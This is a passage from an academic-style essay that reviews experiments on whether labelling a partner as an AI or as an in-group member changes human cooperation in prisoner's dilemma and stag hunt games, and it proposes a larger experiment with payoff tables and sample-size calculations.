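
The main evidence against the view that the effect of labels fades over time comes from a 2019 experiment by Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, which separated what partners were from what people believed they were. In it, 698 people played at least 50 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with the same partner. About half had a human partner and half a learning algorithm, and about half of each group were misinformed about which they had.

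The label had no significant effect in round 1 but did in rounds 2 and 3, even after the researchers accounted for how often the partner had cooperated so far. People were less likely to cooperate with a supposed bot through all 50 rounds, and the gap of about 10 percentage points did not shrink significantly. If labels affected only first impressions, the gap should have been widest in the first round and then closed.

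So the label seems to have changed how people responded to the same behaviour. People might feel they should return a human's cooperation but see a bot's as mere programming. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues told another 190 people they would do better by treating the bot as if it were human, but this made almost no difference.

However, a short-lived prejudice against bots could produce a gap in cooperation that lasts 50 rounds, because each player's choices affect what the other does next, as in Ann's game with tit-for-tat. When people knew that the algorithm was a bot, they defected more, and the algorithm lowered its estimate of what it could earn, which made it less likely to aim for joint cooperation. People who cooperated less in the early rounds therefore probably ended up with less cooperative partners. To separate the effect of prejudice from the effect of the partner's reactions, an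 experimenter would need a partner that behaves the same way whatever the participant does.

Whiting, Gautam and colleagues (2020), in *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation*, also found that people cooperated less with a machine, but mainly for a different reason. Over 15 rounds, two players took turns picking blocks worth different amounts of money. They could choose a safe division that paid both fairly well, or earn more by alternating who got the most valuable set. Alternating was risky because a player who gave up the best blocks in one round had to trust the other to do the same in the next.

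When pairs of people could not communicate, they usually settled on the safe division and never took turns consistently. People playing with a robot that gave no signals cooperated in only about a quarter of rounds. To find out why, Whiting and colleagues replaced the robot with a person who secretly followed the same algorithm. The results were about as bad, although participants thought they were playing with a human.

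The algorithm's strategy was therefore probably the main problem. It aimed for the highest payoffs from the start, sometimes by trying to claim the best blocks every time, while its human partners were looking for something safe and fair. Each of these conditions had only 10 to 12 pairs, so the experiment can't rule out a smaller effect of knowing that the partner is a robot. It does show that an AI can put people off by being too slow to accept the hare.

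### What carries over to a stag hunt

In most of these games, a player does better by defecting, at least in a single round. In a stag hunt, a player whose partner chooses stag does best by choosing it too, so an AI's record of choosing stag should affect people's choices more than a record of cooperation would in a one-round prisoner's dilemma.

The poor results of the unconditionally cooperative agents should not carry over to a stag hunt. If defecting against a cooperator in that experiment had earned 60 points instead of 80, the game would have been a stag hunt with a p* of 0.75. With an agent that always cooperates, stag earns 70 and hare 60, so a player gains nothing by exploiting it. With an agent that breaks its promise 30% of the time, stag earns 52 on average and hare 54. Occasional broken promises, which may have helped in the prisoner's dilemma, would therefore make people choose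 hare.

The finding that a label made no difference in groups of four may not carry over to the stag hunt either. In the public goods game, the bot was one of four contributors, and the others could partly make up for it if it gave too little. In a group stag hunt that needs everyone, one doubtful member can make the hunt fail, so a label that makes people even slightly less sure of the AI could affect the whole group.

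The lasting gap in the 50-round game probably has two causes. Some people may have felt free to exploit a bot, which should matter much less where exploitation costs them money. Others may have doubted that the bot would keep cooperating, and in a stag hunt that doubt can sustain itself if the AI responds to hare by choosing hare. An AI that keeps choosing stag for a few rounds after its partner has chosen hare would give a doubter like Ann time to change her mind, as long as she can see its choices.

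All of these experiments compared the labels "human" and "AI", and none assigned the AI to a group, so they don't show how long the effect of an in-group label would last. That depends on how firmly people hold the expectations the label creates. A shared taste in painters is weak evidence of how an AI will play, so a few rounds might be enough to override it. People may hold on longer to their expectations of an AI linked to a nationality or race, because they had those expectations before the experiment.

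## What a stag hunt can show about a human and an AI

A stag hunt with an AI can show how reliable a person thinks the AI is, and how reliable it has to be before the person will commit to hunting stag. It is a weaker test of coordination, because in most experiments the AI was not predicting what the person would do. The payoffs used so far also can't show whether people follow payoff dominance or risk dominance when the two conflict.

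### Three experiments at the same threshold

Most of the evidence on stag hunts with AI partners or group labels comes from three experiments. Two compared AI partners with human partners, and the third compared in-group and out-group humans. Their payoffs look different, but we can calculate p* = (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)) for each.

| Experiment | R | T | P | S | P − S | R − T | p* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
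| Karpus and colleagues (points) | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Dvorak and colleagues (experimental currency) | 8 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Imagawa and colleagues (yen) | 200 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0.5 |

The threshold is exactly one half every time, so neither outcome is risk-dominant. Most people chose stag in each experiment, but we can't infer from this what they would do if hare were risk-dominant.

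A threshold of one half also limits how many people a label can sway toward stag. In Imagawa and colleagues' experiment, 71% of participants already expected stag from a partner whose group they didn't know. If participants chose by expected payoff, a label could have swayed only the other 29%. At a threshold of 0.7, it could also have swayed those who thought their partner was between 50% and 70% likely to choose stag.

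Some participants may have acted as if the threshold were higher. *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics* (Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi, 2026) simulates humans using prospect theory, in which a loss typically weighs 2.25 times as much as an equal gain. A person who thinks of the safe 50 points from hare as already theirs sees stag as a gamble between gaining 50 and losing 50. Leaving aside the theory's adjustments to probabilities, that person should choose stag only if p is above 2.25/3.25, or about 0.69. We don't know how many participants saw hare this way.

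### Is there an equilibrium to select?

Payoff dominance and risk dominance rank outcomes for two players who are each guessing what the other will do, but the AIs in these experiments were not guessing. Karpus and colleagues programmed their AI to choose stag as often as people had with each other, so a participant who chose stag with the AI in effect chose an 86% chance of 100 points over a guaranteed 50 points. Dvorak and colleagues collected ChatGPT's decisions before their experiment began.

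The threshold p* still applies to such a partner because it depends only on the person's own payoffs. But the arguments for expecting one equilibrium over the other mostly fail. Harsanyi and Selten's original case for joint stag requires each player to see that the other also understands the situation. The global games argument assumes two players who reason about each other's estimates. If the AI follows a fixed policy, the person only has to estimate how often it chooses stag, and could do that from its record.

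People's beliefs about the AI also matter. Karpus and colleagues told participants that the AI "makes its own choices" and was being developed to realise that the outcome depended on both players. A participant who took this literally could have reasoned about the AI as they would about a person.

*Game Theory of Mind* (Yoshida, Dolan and Friston, 2008) models players who differ in how deeply they reason about their partner's goals. The simplest players ignore those goals. Players at the next level assume that their partner ignores theirs, and each further level assumes a partner one level below. In a simulated stag hunt, pairs who reasoned at low levels ended up hunting a rabbit, while pairs who reasoned at high levels hunted the stag. People who think an AI reasons less about them than a human would might therefore be slower to commit to the stag. Their choices alone wouldn't reveal this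 belief, because simple players in the model who care about their partner's payoff can behave exactly like players who reason at higher levels.

People may also dislike gambling on a machine more than gambling on a person. *Social Interaction Promotes Risk Taking in a Stag Hunt Game* (Bolton, Feldhaus and Ockenfels, 2016) found that people take more risk when the uncertainty comes from another person, and suggests that games with shared interests put people in a trusting frame of mind. If an AI seems more like a random device than a partner, people could choose stag with it less often even if they thought the odds were the same and cared no less about the outcome. An in-group label might then work by making the AI seem more like a partner. An experiment could test this with a third condition in which a random device selects stag with a stated probability.

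### An AI that acts for someone

One reply is that many AIs do have something at stake, because they act for people or companies. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* gives the example of Pactum, whose AI agents negotiate with suppliers on behalf of Walmart. ChatGPT likewise played for a real participant in Dvorak and colleagues' experiment.

This gives the AI's side a stake in the result, but the AI still isn't guessing what the other player will do, because ChatGPT's choice was fixed in advance. Someone on the AI's side made a strategic choice during the experiment only when the represented person could decide whether to delegate.

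The distinction affects how we measure the losses from distrust. *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, estimated that AI involvement reduced payoffs in the stag hunt by 7.4%. This figure comes from pairing people's choices towards the AI with each other, as if both players were people who thought they were facing an AI.

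ChatGPT always chose stag, so when a participant chose hare with it, the participant earned 3 units less than by choosing stag, and the person ChatGPT represented earned 7 less. Most of the loss from reduced cooperation therefore falls on the person who used the AI. If the share of people choosing stag falls from 76% to 70%, the participant's average payoff falls from 7.28 to 7.10, or about 2%, and the represented person's falls from 6.32 to 5.90, or about 7%.

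### An AI that adapts

A stronger reply is that an AI can respond to its user. *A dynamic, embodied paradigm to investigate the role of serotonin in decision-making* (Asher, Craig and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes adaptive agents, which adjust to the human player, from agents with a set strategy. A player and an adaptive agent influence each other, as two people do.

*Investigation of autistic traits through strategic decision-making in games with adaptive agents* (Craig, Grossman and Krichmar, 2017) compared the two kinds in a stag hunt in which 104 students chased prey on a grid of 25 squares. To catch the stag, worth 4 points to each player, both had to stand beside it. A hare earned 1 point for whoever caught it, so the threshold was roughly 0.25. Students played 50 games in a row with each agent. One agent picked stag or hare at random at the start of each game and went straight for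 it. Another learned from earlier games, tracked what the student seemed to value, and simulated up to three moves ahead.

Students caught an average of 33.4 stags with the adaptive agent and 20.0 with the random one. They also waited longer beside the stag with the adaptive agent (3.8 seconds against 2.6), which Craig and colleagues interpret as a signal that the students wanted to cooperate.

This doesn't show that people prefer adaptive partners. If the random agent went for the stag in about half of its games, students could have caught only about 25 stags with it, and they caught 80% of those. Students also learned to hunt stags all the time with two simpler agents, one of which kept its target after a win and switched after a loss.

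Differences between students are better evidence that the adaptive agent was a real second player. Students who reported more autistic traits caught somewhat fewer stags with it (correlation −0.28), and according to its internal records, it had learned to favour the stag less with them. With the random agent, the correlation was +0.23. The same adaptive program reached different outcomes with different people, so the players did have an equilibrium to select.

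Adaptive AIs can also help people coordinate. *Cooperating with machines* describes an algorithm that combines learning with signals to its partner. In a variety of repeated two-player games, the algorithm and people cooperated about as much as people did with each other.

If an AI adapts fast enough, the coordination problem can disappear. In *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (2024), 30 people played a different game, in which they tried to keep a cost low while an AI adjusted its actions. When the AI adapted faster, play shifted from the Nash equilibrium towards a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player acts first and anticipates how the other will respond. In a stag hunt, a user who knows that the AI will see and match their choice is choosing only between R and P, so they should choose stag whatever the threshold is.

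Designers can also decide in advance whether an AI will take the risk. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) simulated pairs of learning agents in a stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 2, 2 and 0, which again gives a p* of 0.5. A single setting for risk aversion determined the outcome. The least risk-averse agents settled on joint stag and earned a team return of about 60, while the most risk-averse settled on joint hare and earned about 20. A person paired with one of these agents would have to guess its setting, and a group label would rarely help.

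### When nobody receives the AI's payoff

In Karpus and colleagues' stag hunt, only the human's points were converted to money. If nobody gains when an AI does well, a person who cares about other people has no reason to value its points, so their threshold for choosing stag stays at 0.5. A label could then change the person's choice only by changing how likely they think the AI is to choose stag.

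The reasons people gave support this. Karpus and colleagues asked participants in these games to explain their choices in writing. Those who cooperated with an AI were more likely to mention their own interests, while those who cooperated with a human were more likely to mention mutual interests. People therefore seem less likely to use team reasoning with an AI partner, even when they choose the stag.

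People don't always respond to machines this sensibly, though, as their gifts of lottery tickets showed. If an in-group label made people choose stag more often with an AI whose points were worthless, without changing their expectations, the likely explanation would be a social habit or some attachment to the AI itself.

### What else the game leaves out

The stakes in these experiments were small. In Karpus and colleagues' game, a person who chose stag with the AI risked a dollar to gain another dollar. Dvorak and colleagues paid each pair for only one of 14 interactions, so the 3 units a participant lost by choosing hare with ChatGPT had a small chance of affecting their pay. A person deciding whether to rely on an AI for a month's work has more to lose and more reason to judge the AI by more than its label.

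In some experiments, including the Pig Chase studies and the Klee and Kandinsky experiment, researchers also misled people about their partners. Participants who suspect this may ignore the label, which would make its effect look smaller than it is. Karpus and colleagues avoided deception, and researchers could do the same with minimal groups by randomly assigning both people and copies of an AI to two teams.

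Most of these choices were also made only once and without communication. Many AI teammates can talk, and *Cooperation and Shared Beliefs about Trust in the Assurance Game* suggests that two-way communication may itself create a sense of being in the same group. A group label that affects choices made without communication might therefore add little once a person and an AI have talked.

Results may also differ by country. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* found that people exploit AI agents more readily in some countries than in others. This weakens the earlier comparison between the machine penalty and the in-group effect, because Karpus and colleagues recruited in the United States and Imagawa and colleagues in Japan.

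Labels can also suggest competence. In a simple stag hunt, a partner only has to choose an option, but in a real task it also has to do its part well. If a user thinks an AI is 90% likely to attempt its part and 60% likely to succeed if it tries, then p, the probability that the AI does its part successfully, is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. Telling the user that engineers from their own company trained the AI could raise either number. The user might then commit more often because the AI seems more skilled, rather than because they see it as in-group.

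Finally, users can often stop partway or check the AI's work. With payoffs of 100, 50, 50 and 0, suppose a user who sees that the AI has failed can still get 25 points instead of 0. The threshold for relying on the AI then falls from 0.5 to 25/75, or about 0.33, much as leaving a failing chase early lowers it in Pig Chase.

Checking whether the AI will do its part changes the decision more. Suppose the user can give up 10 points to find out before choosing stag or hare. The table shows the expected payoff of each option.

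| Believed chance that the AI does its part | Take the hare | Commit without checking | Check, then choose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 50 | 10 | 45 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 65 |
| 0.7 | 50 | 70 | 75 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 90 | 85 |

Checking is best when the user's belief is between 0.2 and 0.8. A label that raises the belief from 0.4 to 0.6 therefore doesn't change what the user does, although it would have moved the user from hare to stag in the ordinary game. But if the label raises the belief from 0.7 to 0.9, the user hunts stag without checking. If the AI does its part only half the time, the user then earns 50 on average instead of 65.

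### When more trust does harm

A label can make people trust an AI more without making it any more reliable. Suppose the payoffs are the same, Ann can't check what the AI will do, and the AI does its part 30% of the time. Hunting stag earns her 0.3 × 100 = 30 points on average, while hunting hare earns a safe 50. If an in-group label raises her estimate of the chance that the AI will do its part from 40% to 60%, she switches from hare to stag and loses an average of 20 points each time. If the AI did its part 90% of the time, the same switch would gain her an average of 40 points.

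In Imagawa and colleagues' study, 12 more people in every 100 chose stag with an in-group partner than with an out-group one. If a label on an AI had the same effect, every 100 users would together lose 240 points with the unreliable AI and gain 480 with the reliable one.

When two people trust each other more, their trust can become justified because both act on it. If Ann and Bob each raise their estimate of the probability that the other will choose stag from 0.4 to 0.6, both switch to stag, and each turns out to be right about the other. An AI with a fixed policy is no more likely to choose stag after Ann starts trusting it. An adaptive AI is an intermediate case, because it could learn from Ann's decision to commit and choose stag more often.

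The existing experiments couldn't show this harm because their AIs chose stag so often. With such partners, anything that leads people to choose stag more often raises their average earnings. An experimenter can judge whether a label helps people only by comparing what people expect the AI to do with what it does.

### The missing experiment

No single stag hunt experiment has yet varied the group label, the threshold and whether the partner is a machine, but experiments with people have covered parts of this design. *Dynamic investment and coordination in teams* (2026) varied 1 − p*, the range of beliefs for which stag is the better choice, and scored participants on how strongly they responded. *Let's Dance Together* used a group stag hunt that paid $10 if everyone joined in, $7 for the safe option and nothing to anyone who joined in when someone else did not. The threshold is therefore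 a 0.7 chance that all the partners join in.

The new experiment could use the three games below.

| | p* = 0.3 | p* = 0.5 | p* = 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R (both stag) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| T (hare against stag) | 65 | 75 | 85 |
| P (both hare) | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| S (stag alone) | 35 | 25 | 15 |

In all three games, joint stag earns each player 50 points more than joint hare, and (R − T) + (P − S), which determines how many points a mistake loses, is also 50. Differences in behavior between the games should therefore mostly reflect the threshold p*. Hare's payoff unavoidably becomes somewhat less certain as p* rises when the other two quantities are fixed.

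Each participant would be in one of six conditions, with a human or AI partner given an in-group label, an out-group label or no label. A real person should receive the partner's points in every condition, so that the human and AI conditions differ only in who makes the decision. When the partner is an AI, the instructions shouldn't mention that person's group, or participants might apply the label to the person instead of the AI. The AI should also receive the participant's group label whenever a human partner would, because Jin and Yamagishi found favouritism only when both players knew each other's group.

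Participants would play all three games in random order without feedback. This could change how often they choose stag overall, as Dal Bó and colleagues found when they showed people many games at once, but it would affect every label group in the same way.

In each game, participants would also state the probability, from 0 to 100%, that their partner will choose stag. General questions about trust are a poor substitute, since *Cooperation and Shared Beliefs about Trust in the Assurance Game* reports that generalised trust did not strongly predict choices in a stag hunt. Half the participants could state the probability before choosing and half afterwards. Karpus and colleagues found the order made no difference to choices. They didn't pay for accurate predictions, because people might then hedge by choosing stag and predicting hare. Paying for either the choice or the prediction, picked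 at random, would reduce this problem.

Participants would rate the partner's competence, meaning how likely it is to understand the payoffs and carry out its choice without error. If an in-group label raised these ratings as well as expected cooperation, people might be responding to apparent skill. At the end, participants with an AI partner would see how it chose in ten earlier games and then decide again. The three main views predict different results.

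| View | Effect of an in-group label on expected cooperation | Effect on choices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Group labels carry over to AI | Similar for AI and human partners | Similar for both, and largest where p* is close to many people's beliefs |
| Machine status outweighs any label | Clear for humans, small or absent for AI | People choose stag less often with an in-group AI than with an unlabelled human |
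| Behaviour outweighs labels | Present at first, gone once people see the AI's record | Same pattern |

If a label instead makes people give the partner's payoff a quarter of the weight they give their own, the three thresholds fall to 0.18, 0.30 and 0.42. People would then choose stag more often without expecting more cooperation. If people chose stag less often with an AI than with a human but expected both to cooperate equally often, it would be because they were indifferent to the person the AI plays for or disliked taking a risk on a machine.

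The experiment would have to be large. Imagawa and colleagues' in-group label raised stag choices from 71% to 78%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise between two separate groups, at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.71 × 0.29 + 0.78 × 0.22) / 0.07² ≈ 600

The six groups together would need about 3,600 people. If each person played with every kind of partner, the study would need far fewer, but participants might guess its purpose.

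Showing that a label works less well on an AI than on a human is even harder, because researchers must compare two differences. If the label added 7 points with humans and nothing with AI, a study using a single game would need about 1,300 people in each of four groups. Researchers must also recruit extra people because some will fail the comprehension tests. In Karpus and colleagues' first four experiments, 32% of those who logged in failed, and at that rate researchers would need about 5,300 volunteers to end up with 3,600.
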